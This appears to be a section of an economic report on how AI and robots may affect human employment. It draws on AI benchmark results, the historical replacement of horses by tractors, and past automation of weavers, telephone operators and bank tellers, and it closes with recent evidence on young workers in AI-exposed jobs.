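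In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a personal situation and read a reply. Replies written by AI made them feel more heard than replies written by other people, but they felt less heard when they knew that a reply came from AI. They therefore placed some value on having a human author, apart from what the reply said.

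Neither experiment shows what people would pay if a human cost a hundred times as much as a machine. Music gives some idea. A subscription to almost all recorded music costs about $12 a month, yet in 2024 the average ticket for the world's hundred biggest tours cost more than $130. But concerts don't support many musicians, because one singer can entertain 50,000 people at once. The economist Alan Krueger estimated that the top 1% of performers took about 60% of concert revenue in 2017. Care would spread its income among more workers, because a nurse can wash only one patient at a time.

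Judges differ because the person who loses a trial isn't a customer. Courts need people to accept their decisions, and people can hold a human judge responsible for them. European data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face decisions with legal effects made by a computer alone. Restrepo lists judicial work among the tasks that might stay human without holding back growth. Keeping judges human depends more on law than on demand, so a government that wanted faster or more obedient courts could replace them.

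### Whether human services could support everyone

Buyers' preference for human workers protects wages only if they spend enough on it. Suppose machines make world output ten times larger, about $1,150 trillion a year, and buyers spend 5% of that on services they want people to provide. That is about $57 trillion, roughly what all the world's workers earn today. Shared equally among 3.6 billion workers, it would pay each about $16,000 a year.

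That result depends on spending on human services growing as fast as the economy. Thompson and colleagues offer some support for this, noting that people spend more of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. But people may want a human teacher mainly because human teachers are still better. If spending on human services stayed at its present level in dollars while people moved into them from other jobs, many more workers would have to share the same income.

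Thompson and colleagues propose defining AGI more loosely, as AI that can do enough tasks to let output grow indefinitely, even if it can't do all of them. In their example, the value of an extra hour of human-only work stays below a fixed limit however rich the economy becomes. Athletes would keep their jobs, but their pay would not rise, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model the people who did the last essential tasks would receive almost everything. Wages therefore depend on whether the rest of the economy can grow without the human work, as well as on whether a machine can do it.

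Where the buyers live matters too. An elderly person in Japan can pay a nurse in Osaka, but can't easily pay someone in Dhaka for help with bathing or a haircut. Countries that own few machines would have to sell human services to visitors, send workers abroad or receive money in some other way.

### How much paid work AI can do now

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole jobs that clients have paid freelancers to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 per project. An AI agent attempts each project, and human evaluators compare its result with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, they count the project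 as automated only if a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good.

*Remote Labor Index*, the paper that introduced the test in October 2025, reported a best score of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the scores for July 2026.

| AI system | Share of projects automated |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
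| Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leader | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

Fable 5's score covers 218 of the projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have automated 14.6%, still far more than any other system. Companies have released stronger models since July, so the best score may now be higher. The top score rose more than sixfold in less than a year, but that rate is a poor guide to the long term because the score can't exceed 100% and the easiest projects were probably automated first.

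AI models scored much higher on GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, from nursing to property management. A typical task takes a person about seven hours and produces a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Other professionals compare an AI's answer with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in just under 48% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 71% for its own GPT-5.2.

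In the autumn of 2025, AI matched professionals in nearly half of the tasks on one test but in only one project out of 40 on the other. Task length explains some of the difference. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting each hour of work right, it would complete a seven-hour task 70% of the time and a 25-hour project only 28% of the time. The kind of work also matters. Language models are good at reports and spreadsheets, but many of the freelance projects need video, sound or three-dimensional designs, which are hard for an agent to check. GDPval also gives the AI all the background it needs in advance. A report with a small mistake can still win a comparison, while a client may reject an entire animation because one file won't open.

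Neither score measures the share of jobs that AI could take. Both tests use self-contained assignments, so they leave out parts of a job such as finding out what a client really wants, persuading colleagues and dealing with the consequences of a mistake. They also provide little evidence about how well people and AI work together. An agent that fails to finish a project alone may still do most of it for a freelancer who corrects the rest, which could reduce the number of freelancers needed (What happened when human occupations were automated).

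### Robots at work

Most of the world's work can't be done from a computer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, places that nobody has arranged for them. A factory can put each part in the same position for a robot arm, but a nurse or plumber works in rooms where things are in different places each day.

In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest organised by Stanford researchers, AI systems controlled a simulated robot through 50 household chores. The winner earned 26% of the available score, which included credit for partly finished chores. A real kitchen would probably be harder, because a physical robot's fingers wear out. Bayesian Investor points instead to research robots that have learned delicate tasks such as tying shoelaces and folding laundry. Robots can therefore make the necessary movements, but an employer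 needs one that can do so all day in an unfamiliar house without breaking anything.

Self-driving cars are the main exception. The AI Index reports that they have reached mass deployment with promising early safety records. Waymo, the largest American operator, was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in the spring of 2025. Roads are less orderly than factories, so this is good evidence that machines can learn physical work in public places. But roads have lanes, signs and rules that a building site or a hospital ward lacks. A car also mostly has to avoid touching things, while a carer has to lift and wash people.

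Driverless cars also took a long time to develop. Jones points out that more than 20 years have passed since they first completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in 2005. Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 15 years after that race. If household robots took as long from the shoelace and laundry demonstrations of 2024, they would enter ordinary service in about 2039. They could arrive sooner, because developers can now train one model for many kinds of movement, whereas early driverless cars relied on software written only for driving.

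## Why working horses disappeared

Engines took several decades to replace horses, much as robots may take decades to replace nurses and plumbers. Engines eventually took over nearly all of the horses' work, and this is the one familiar case of machines replacing almost a whole class of workers.

The number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) gives 4.3 million for 1840, which would make the rise nearer fivefold. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a history of the American farm tractor, puts the peak on farms at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1960 farms had fewer than 3 million, so the number had halved about every 13 years. Horses disappeared even faster from cities and mines. The number off farms fell from about 3.45 million in 1910 to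 380,000 in 1925.

### Why railways increased the demand for horses

Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830. A railway opened between the two cities that year, and by 1833 only one coach was left. But trains stopped at stations, and horses had to take passengers and goods the rest of the way. There was far more to carry because railways made long journeys cheap. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the use of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

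Horse numbers grew despite the telegraph, which put the Pony Express out of business. That service had used only a few hundred horses.

*The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026) quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey, who advises workers to ask whether they are coal or a horse. Better steam engines increased the demand for coal because they burned it. For most of the nineteenth century, each new railway also increased the demand for horses, since a train could replace a horse only where there were rails. A lorry could go almost anywhere a cart could, including the last mile from the station.

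### A team or a tractor

The first petrol tractors were huge machines that could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing maize. The Farmall of 1924 could do both, and rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, made tractors better at hauling. Until then, a farmer who bought a tractor usually had to keep some horses as well. The tractor was worth buying if

T < n × k + h × w,

where T is its yearly cost, n the number of horses it replaces, k the yearly upkeep of a horse, h the hours of work it saves and w the hourly wage.

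Hampson and Christophersen (1932), in *Tractor and Horse Power in the Wheat Area of South Dakota*, found that a small tractor cost about $497 to own and run in 1930, not counting the driver's labor. Fuel and oil came to $224, repairs to $48, and interest, depreciation and taxes to $225. The depreciation spreads the purchase price over the tractor's life, which they estimated at about eight years. The average small tractor worked 62 ten-hour days a year.

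On Iowa farms in the same period, a horse cost between $60 and $110 a year to keep, about three-quarters of it for feed. Suppose upkeep is $80, not counting the farmer's time, each horse needs 60 hours of care a year, and horses take twice as long as the tractor to do the same fieldwork. The tractor then saves 620 hours in the field and another 60 for every horse it replaces.

| Horses replaced | Yearly saving at 25 cents an hour | Yearly saving at 50 cents an hour |
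|---|---|---|
| 2 | $345 | $530 |
| 4 | $535 | $750 |
| 6 | $725 | $970 |

At the lower wage, a $497 tractor loses money if it replaces two horses and just pays for itself if it replaces four. At the higher wage, replacing two is enough. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, think wages largely explain why tractors spread slowly at first and quickly later. Farm wages, adjusted for inflation, fell by half between 1930 and 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more human labour than tractors, so they became unprofitable when wages rose, and tractors also kept improving.

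Part of the cost of keeping a horse was the land needed to feed it. A horse ate the crops from about three acres a year, so a farmer who replaced four horses could grow food for sale on 12 more acres. In 1915 horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres, about a quarter of American cropland.

Falling prices protected horses for a while. Between 1915 and 1925, the real price of a grown horse fell by more than half, and hay became cheaper too, partly because fewer horses were eating it. If upkeep in the example drops from $80 to $50, a tractor that replaces four horses saves only $415 at the lower wage, and the farmer keeps the team. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this is why earlier studies found little difference in cost between horses and tractors. In 1940, four-fifths of the farms with tractors still had draught animals.

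But cheap feed couldn't protect horses indefinitely. If a tractor replaces six horses, the labour it saves is worth $490 at 50 cents an hour, so it would almost pay for itself even if horses cost nothing to buy or feed. Even a comparative advantage in ploughing didn't help a horse whose work was worth less than its upkeep.

Horses also lost value in places with hardly any tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet horse prices had halved since 1920 because northern farms and cities needed fewer animals. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages similarly fall even in jobs that machines can't do.

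### How the population fell

A breeder needs to know whether a grown horse will sell for more than it costs to raise. Olmstead and Rhode measure this with a ratio they jokingly call "Dobbin's q":

q = price of a grown horse / cost of raising a colt to age three.

The ratio q is the price of a grown horse divided by the cost of raising a colt. If a grown horse sells for $90 and raising a colt costs $120, q is 0.75, and buying a horse is cheaper than breeding one. In a statistical analysis, a lasting 10% fall in q reduced the number of colts per horse by about 7 to 9%.

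Breeders cut back quickly. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, which sire mules) peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen by more than two-thirds by the mid-1920s. In 1931 the US Department of Agriculture warned that farmers were breeding only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the population. The average age of working animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12 in 1935.

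Most of the decline in working horses happened because owners didn't replace animals that died. Slaughter accounted for less of it. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered 19,000, or 6%. The share rose later but never reached half. Those figures leave out uninspected slaughter, but many farmers were fond of their old horses and kept them after buying a tractor.

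The number of horses fell as a direct result of their economic obsolescence, because the people who paid for their work also decided how many would be born. Employers don't decide how many children people have. If wages collapsed, people with no other income might have fewer children or die younger, but people with enough income from elsewhere could have as many children as before.

### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

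For about 600 years before 1900, the number of horses per person in England, and later in the United States, stayed roughly level or rose, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Canals let one horse pull 50 times as much as it could on a road. Some observers expected this to put most transport horses out of work, but cheaper transport led to more cargo. Predictions during those centuries that horses would disappear were wrong. Horse numbers then collapsed over about 40 years.

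When working horses began to disappear, people were still confident that farms would keep some. A 1915 booklet advertising tractors said that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. Small Farmer's Journal's *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South* quotes a southern farming paper's view that animals with thousands of years of service would not disappear on an inventor's orders.

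The horse example is a good reply to anyone who thinks two centuries of rising employment prove that people will always find work. It doesn't show that a collapse is coming, because a long stable record would look the same whether or not one was. The human record is also somewhat stronger evidence than the record for horses, since people have moved between very different kinds of work, while horses mostly pulled and carried.

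The decline was visible earlier in breeding and new acquisitions than in the total number of horses. Stallion registrations peaked about three years before the number of horses on farms did. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30% of the new pulling power farmers acquired each year, although they still supplied 60% of all farm pulling power in 1930. If human work declined in a similar way, the number of people training for an occupation might fall well before the number working in it.

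### How people differ from horses

The comparison between humans and horses is still popular. Edwards (2026) reports that two Goldman Sachs analysts examined it in January 2026, and summarises their view as that it is quite worrying, but not too much. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue against it by pointing to what people can do, what they want from one another, and the power they have outside the labour market.

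People have a much wider range of skills than horses. By 1960, tractors had replaced the labour of about 1.7 million farm workers as well as most of the horses, but only the workers could look for jobs in factories and offices (What happened when human occupations were automated). In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought it unlikely that machines would take over from human labour within ten years, and they were right. But their examples of human advantages included common sense and coming up with useful new ideas, and AI has since become much better at both. Tractors also began by doing only one or two jobs, and changes to their design gradually allowed them to do the rest. A wide range of skills therefore protects people only while machines lack some of those skills.

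Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider the desire for human company the strongest reason to expect work to continue. They reject the more common argument that work will continue because human wants are unlimited. Demand can grow without preserving work for those who used to meet it. American farms used more than four times as much pulling power in 1960 as in 1910, but by then horses supplied almost none of it. Demand for human workers depends on whether buyers specifically want a person, as they may in a teacher or therapist (Which work might remain with people).

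Horses have kept some work of this kind. The United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, nearly all kept for recreation. Unlike horses, people can hire one another, so their preference for human company could support many more jobs, provided that those with the preference also have money.

Horses owned nothing, including the land that fed them. By 1960, landowners had put almost all of those 93 million acres to other uses. A person who owned the land could have lived on the rent. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5% of total wealth. Billions of people therefore own so little that their position is closer to the horse's than to the landowner's.

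Horses also depended on people to defend their interests. The Horse Association of America blamed tractors for farm bankruptcies in the early 1920s, but farmers kept buying them. People can defend their own interests by voting, and could revolt if governments ignored them. Alaskans approved the fund that pays their oil dividend by two to one, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee expect voters to consider restricting technologies that destroy jobs.

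Rules can keep older methods in use. Many Amish communities still farm with horses because their churches restrict tractors. But the Amish made that choice for their own reasons, and the benefit to horses was incidental. People can push for rules that protect them by voting or revolting, but they can rely on this only while governments still have to respond (Whether faster copying would displace people).

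### What zero demand for labour would require

Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, asks what would have to happen for demand for human labour to fall to zero. The price of a cup of coffee pays the barista, but also the roaster, the lorry driver, the farmer and the people who built the lorry. Demand would reach zero only if no purchase anywhere paid a person at any stage of production. If sᵢ is the share of all spending that goes to product i, and lᵢ the part of its price that pays for human labour at every stage, then labour's share of spending is

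S = s₁l₁ + s₂l₂ + …

Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy completely, and human labour accounts for at least 30% of the price of everything else. Then S is at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it follows only if both assumed percentages are right.

Zero is also too strict a test of obsolescence. By that standard even horses aren't obsolete, since Lowrey counts 700,000 still working on American farms in 2015. People need enough to live on, and 4.5% of today's world output, split equally among the world's workers, would give each only about $1,400 a year. Albrecht's floor could therefore leave workers destitute or give them a modest living, depending on how much the economy grows and how evenly wages are distributed.

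The share could also keep shrinking. Albrecht discusses an argument by Philip Trammell, who compares human services to original Coca-Cola. Many people still like the drink, but its share of the American soft drinks market has fallen from half to less than a fifth because companies invented so many other drinks. AI could likewise invent new goods and entertainments that would compete with human services for people's money and time.

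Albrecht replies with figures for the shift towards services that Thompson and colleagues also mention. About two-thirds of American consumer spending now goes to services, whereas most went to goods in 1929, and workers receive a larger share of the income from services. He cites research that attributes more than 75% of such shifts to rising incomes and less than 25% to changing prices. These figures are good evidence about what people buy when machines are much better at making goods than at providing services, but weaker evidence about AGI, which could provide the services too. Similarly, the growth of station traffic was poor evidence about what would happen to horses once there were lorries.

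## What happened when human occupations were automated

Machines have replaced people in some occupations as completely as tractors replaced horses in ploughing. Unlike the horses, the displaced workers could look for other jobs. People already working in these occupations often lost a great deal, but most of those who would otherwise have entered them found other work.

### Hand-loom weavers

In 1780 about 37,000 people in Britain wove cotton on hand looms, mostly in their own cottages. Factories then began to spin yarn by machine, which made yarn cheap and raised the demand for weavers, much as railways raised the demand for horses (Why working horses disappeared). By 1820 there were 240,000 hand-loom weavers. But the spinning machines also took work from a great many women who had spun at home.

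Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, works out what weavers earned from the prices of yarn and cloth. A manufacturer supplied the yarn and paid for each finished piece, so a weaver's weekly income was

(price of a piece − cost of the yarn − manufacturer's costs and profit) × pieces woven in a week.

Around 1770 weavers earned about 30% less than building labourers. Between 1793 and 1817, when weavers were scarce, they earned about a third more than the labourers. But yarn accounted for most of the price of cloth, so a small fall in the price of cloth cut weavers' incomes sharply. On Allen's figures, a fall from 300 to 245 pence a piece would have cut their earnings almost in half.

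Weavers' high earnings made it worthwhile to develop a power loom. The one that William Horrocks patented in 1802 passed the thread across the cloth 35 times a minute, averaged over a working day, while a good hand weaver managed 65. But a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, and the women who tended it earned less than hand weavers. Another new machine prepared the yarn in advance, which let one weaver and an assistant run two looms. At 13 hours a day, six days a week, two of Horrocks's looms would have woven about 3.7 pieces a week, compared with 2.1 for a man at a hand loom. Allen calculates that if weavers had still earned 30% less than labourers, a power loom would have had to run twice as fast to compete, a speed that engineers reached only around 1820.

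| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms | Share of cloth from power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | Hundreds | About 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Hand-loom weavers' earnings collapsed in the 1820s, but their numbers hardly fell until the 1830s. They kept weaving for less money, much as Leontief's horses might have stayed in use for a while if they had been fed fewer oats. Their incomes dropped to bare subsistence, and by the middle of the century a building labourer earned three to four times as much. After 1832 the number of weavers halved about every seven years.

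Low wages delayed the power loom longer in Ireland. Cotton power looms could weave linen with small changes, but in the 1840s men in Ulster still wove it by hand for about a shilling a day, and a machine could hardly do it for less. The Famine then killed or drove out so many people that wages rose, and power looms spread in the 1850s.

Young people who entered the labour market later had better prospects. Building labourers' real wages rose throughout the period, and Allen dates the general rise in British real wages from around the 1840s. A boy who learned hand weaving at 15 in 1815 would have been about 40 by then. Allen's figures describe the occupation as a whole, so they can't show how many weavers found other work and how many stayed at the loom until they died. Some of the early figures are estimates based on the quantity of yarn and an assumed output per weaver.

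### American farm workers

About 40% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and fewer than 2% did by 2000. Tractors, combine harvesters, milking machines and mechanical cotton pickers saved labour, while fertiliser and better seeds raised the output of each acre. The change was fastest in the middle of the century, when the number of people living on farms fell from about 30 million in 1940 to under 10 million in 1970.

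People who owned no land lost the most. Sharecroppers in the South farmed a landowner's fields in return for part of the crop, and a landowner who bought a tractor needed fewer of them. The census counted about 776,000 sharecroppers in the South in 1930 and 541,000 in 1940. Part of the fall came from a federal policy, begun in 1933, of paying landowners to plant less cotton. The sharecroppers lost their places when unemployment was very high, and in the early 1930s some people who had lost city jobs were moving back to the land. Leaving a farm was much easier in the 1940s and 1950s, when factories were hiring.

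Farm employment fell partly because many farmers' children took other work, which shrank the farm workforce without anyone losing a job. *The Human Side of Structural Transformation* (Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo, 2022) found that, across many countries, this generational shift accounted for nearly half of the twentieth-century decline in farm employment. It attributed much of the shift to schooling.

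Because farm employment fell almost everywhere in the country, it is hard to separate the effect of machines from the effect of better-paid work in towns. Farmers bought machines partly because their workers were already leaving.

### Telephone operators

Telephone exchanges are a better test because American cities automated them in different years. In 1920, operators connected nearly every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. They made up about 2% of all working women and 4% of young, white, American-born ones. AT&T, which ran most of the network, then began to install dial telephones and switching machines. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but switching it to dial service took a few minutes. By 1940, 60% of AT&T's telephones had dials, although the last manual exchange stayed in use until 1978.

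Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing. Lawrence and Lowell, two mill towns in Massachusetts, are ten miles apart. Lawrence got dial telephones in December 1924 and Lowell in March 1939. If employment in the two towns would otherwise have changed by the same amount, then

effect of automation = change in Lawrence − change in Lowell.

Feigenbaum and Gross compared 2,845 towns and cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had automated their telephone exchanges by 1940. They used the complete census records for 1910 to 1940 and accounted for city size, because AT&T generally automated larger cities first. The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80% as soon as a city automated.

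Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 women who already worked as telephone operators from one census to the next. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to find them. They compared each operator with similar working women from the same neighbourhood. Ten years later, operators in automated cities were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in other cities, which cut the share who stayed in the job by about a third. Operators who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women who still worked, former operators were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation.

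These effects would have been larger if more women had planned to stay in the job. Up to 40% of operators left each year, and many stopped working when they married. At the highest rate, a company with 100 operators had to hire 40 new ones a year, or 400 over a decade. Over time, automation therefore eliminated far more openings for young women than there were operators at any one time.

Even so, Feigenbaum and Gross found that the share of young women who worked did not fall. Among those with jobs, the mix of occupations changed.

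| Occupation | Change in its share of young women's jobs |
|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.5 points |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.5 points |
| Restaurant worker | +0.8 points |
| Beauty parlour worker or office machine operator | +0.2 points |

Some of these gains are automatic, since the shares must add up to 100%. But if the other occupations had kept the same proportions relative to one another, secretarial work would have gained less than 0.2 percentage points and restaurants less than 0.1. Women in their early twenties often found secretarial jobs that paid about as well as switchboard work. Teenagers more often ended up in restaurant jobs, which paid less.

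The finding that employment didn't fall is uncertain. Automation removed operator jobs held by 0.66% of young women in these cities, while their overall employment rate changed by 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. That margin is too wide to rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced by other work. The wage data are also too imprecise to rule out a change of up to 10%.

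Recovery also depended on the rest of the economy. Employment did fall after automation in the cities where the Great Depression was most severe. AT&T didn't hire Black operators until after 1940, so the results describe young white women, who probably had more alternatives than other women did.

### Bank tellers

The first cash machine in an American bank opened in 1969, and by 2010 there were about 400,000. The economist James Bessen used this case in *Toil and Technology* (2015) to argue that automating part of a job need not reduce the number of people who do it. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. The number of tellers in those branches therefore changed by a factor of

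(13/20) × 1.43 ≈ 0.93,

a fall of only 7%. Nationally, the number of tellers even grew for some years after 2000. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling accounts and loans.

Bessen's explanation is plausible but incomplete. States and Congress were also removing limits on where banks could open branches, so some of the new branches would probably have opened anyway.

The number of tellers later fell sharply as customers began using their phones for banking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than 550,000 tellers in 2010 and about 350,000 in 2023, and expected the number to keep falling. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but phone banking left many customers with no reason to visit one. Someone looking at teller employment in 2005 could easily have concluded that the job had survived automation.

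Many tellers leave within a few years, so banks could shrink their staff mainly by hiring fewer of them. That probably made the decline easier on existing tellers than the switch to dial telephones was on operators over 25, but employment totals don't track what happened to individual tellers.

### Where new work comes from

Tellers kept their jobs for as long as cheaper branches led to enough new ones. The same reasoning applies to any occupation. Suppose machines let each worker produce m times as much and the price falls in proportion. If a 1% fall in price raises sales by about ε%, employment in the occupation is multiplied by

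m^(ε − 1).

When output per worker rises tenfold and prices fall in proportion, employment more than triples if the price elasticity of demand is 1.5 and falls by more than two-thirds if it is 0.5. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so better machinery eliminated most farm jobs. But they bought much more cloth as it got cheaper in the nineteenth century. Bessen found that machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in American mills over that century, yet the number of factory weavers grew. British hand-loom weavers didn't benefit from such growth, because the new jobs were in factories and mostly went to other people.

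Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo developed a framework that, like Jones and Tonetti's model, divides the whole economy into tasks. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose work, which is called the displacement effect. Two things can offset the loss. Cheaper output leaves buyers with more money to spend, and some of that money pays for tasks that people still do. Firms may also invent new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. Since total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share,

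growth in total wages ≈ growth in output + growth in the labour share.

If a machine lowers labour's share of income from 60% to 57%, total wages fall unless output rises by more than about 5%. A machine therefore harms workers most when it is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it displaces them while adding little to output.

The dial telephone came close to this. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that it saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after installing it, so cheaper calls can't explain why other jobs grew. After a city automated, most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had never employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor who couldn't compete with the telephone company for staff before might have hired a stenographer to take notes on patients. This suggests that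 firms found new uses for women who would otherwise have worked at a switchboard. But Feigenbaum and Gross found no such pattern in restaurants, where existing kinds of work may have expanded instead.

In a version of the model that Allen describes, the economy tends to correct itself. Automation lowers wages, which makes it more profitable to invent tasks for human workers. But the correction may come too late for the people who lost their jobs. British weavers' earnings collapsed about twenty years before real wages began to rise generally.

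In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the balance between displacement and new tasks in the United States.

| Period | Yearly loss of labour demand from displacement | Yearly gain from new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | 0.48% | 0.47% |
| 1987–2017 | 0.70% | 0.35% |

For forty years, new tasks for workers almost offset the displacement caused by automation. After that, displacement was twice as large as the effect of new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer these estimates from changes in each industry's labour share, so the estimates may include other causes of a falling share, such as weaker competition between firms.

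### Industrial robots and new job titles

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured displacement more directly in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose industries adopted many robots between 1990 and 2007 with those whose industries adopted few. A booming American industry might buy robots and hire people at the same time, so they predicted each area's exposure from how fast the same industries adopted robots in Europe.

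Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%, even after allowing for the cheaper goods that other areas could buy. If 60% of adults work, there are about 1,670 adults for every thousand workers, so each robot eliminated about three jobs. But the United States added only about one robot per thousand workers over the period they studied, so the total loss was a few hundred thousand jobs in a workforce of well over 100 million.

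In Germany, by contrast, Dauth and colleagues found that each robot removed about two manufacturing jobs but that growth in services made up for them. Most existing factory workers stayed with their employers, often in different roles, while fewer young people took factory jobs. The difference between the two countries suggests that a robot's effect depends partly on employers, unions and the other jobs available.

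*New Frontiers* (David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, 2024) tracked the creation of new kinds of work by comparing the lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau has used since 1940. About 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Before 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then, it has been mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in poorly paid services.

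This is strong evidence that people have kept finding new kinds of work, but 60% probably exaggerates how different that work is. Many new titles are narrower versions of old ones, as "medical stenographer" is of "stenographer". The figure also doesn't mean that 60% of the jobs of 1940 disappeared, because the workforce has roughly tripled since then. New occupations can also come too late to help displaced workers, as web design did for a switchboard operator who lost her job in 1930.

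### Young workers and current AI

The most detailed American evidence on AI so far also concerns new entrants. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Its main measure of exposure estimates how much of an occupation's work language models could help with or take over.

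Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. This rules out mass displacement at these firms, at least so far. But workers aged 22 to 25 fared very differently in different occupations. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The gap is

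1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%.

About half of the 19% gap comes from the growth of other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs. The gap has kept growing since July 2025, when it was 15% by the same measure.

Firms have mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay has barely changed. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The dial telephone also reduced entry-level hiring, but it displaced many women already working as operators. AI has not yet displaced existing workers on a visible scale.

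Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at the knowledge people learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a beginner has to offer. Experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down. Data on how people use Anthropic's Claude fit this explanation. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users tend to have Claude do tasks for them. In occupations where they use it more as a helper, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

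If that explanation is correct, experienced workers may be safe only for a time, because their advantage would shrink as AI learned from more practical work. Firms also need to hire beginners now if they want experienced workers later, unless they expect AI to be able to do the experienced workers' jobs by then.

### Whether AI caused the gap

One competing explanation is remote work. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can be done from home, and beginners are harder to train when their colleagues are elsewhere, so employers might have stopped hiring them even without AI. There is some evidence that distance makes training harder. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found that programmers at a large American company received more comments on their code when they sat near their teammates. But the gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work, partly using Lambert and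 Schindler's data on how common it is in each occupation. This control is imperfect, because the share of people working from home is a poor measure of how well a firm trains beginners. But remote work also doesn't obviously explain why the decline is concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks.

Higher interest rates are another possible cause. The US central bank began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies soon cut back on hiring. But the gap kept growing long after rates peaked, and it remains even without technology firms and computer occupations in the sample.

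Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the gap shrinks when the comparison allows for how much schooling each occupation requires. Something unrelated to AI may have harmed graduates in general, or AI may have harmed them because their jobs rely most on written knowledge. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, unemployment among recent American graduates had already risen above the rate for all workers before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't have started their difficulties. In the payroll data, occupations more and less exposed to AI had also diverged during the pandemic, but they had returned to roughly their earlier positions by November 2022.

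The payroll sample has too many large firms, manufacturers and AI-exposed occupations, and too few shops and restaurants. National surveys show a similar but smaller gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. They also acknowledge that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. Earlier versions of the study used those estimates for their headline result, but the new one uses the simpler comparison.

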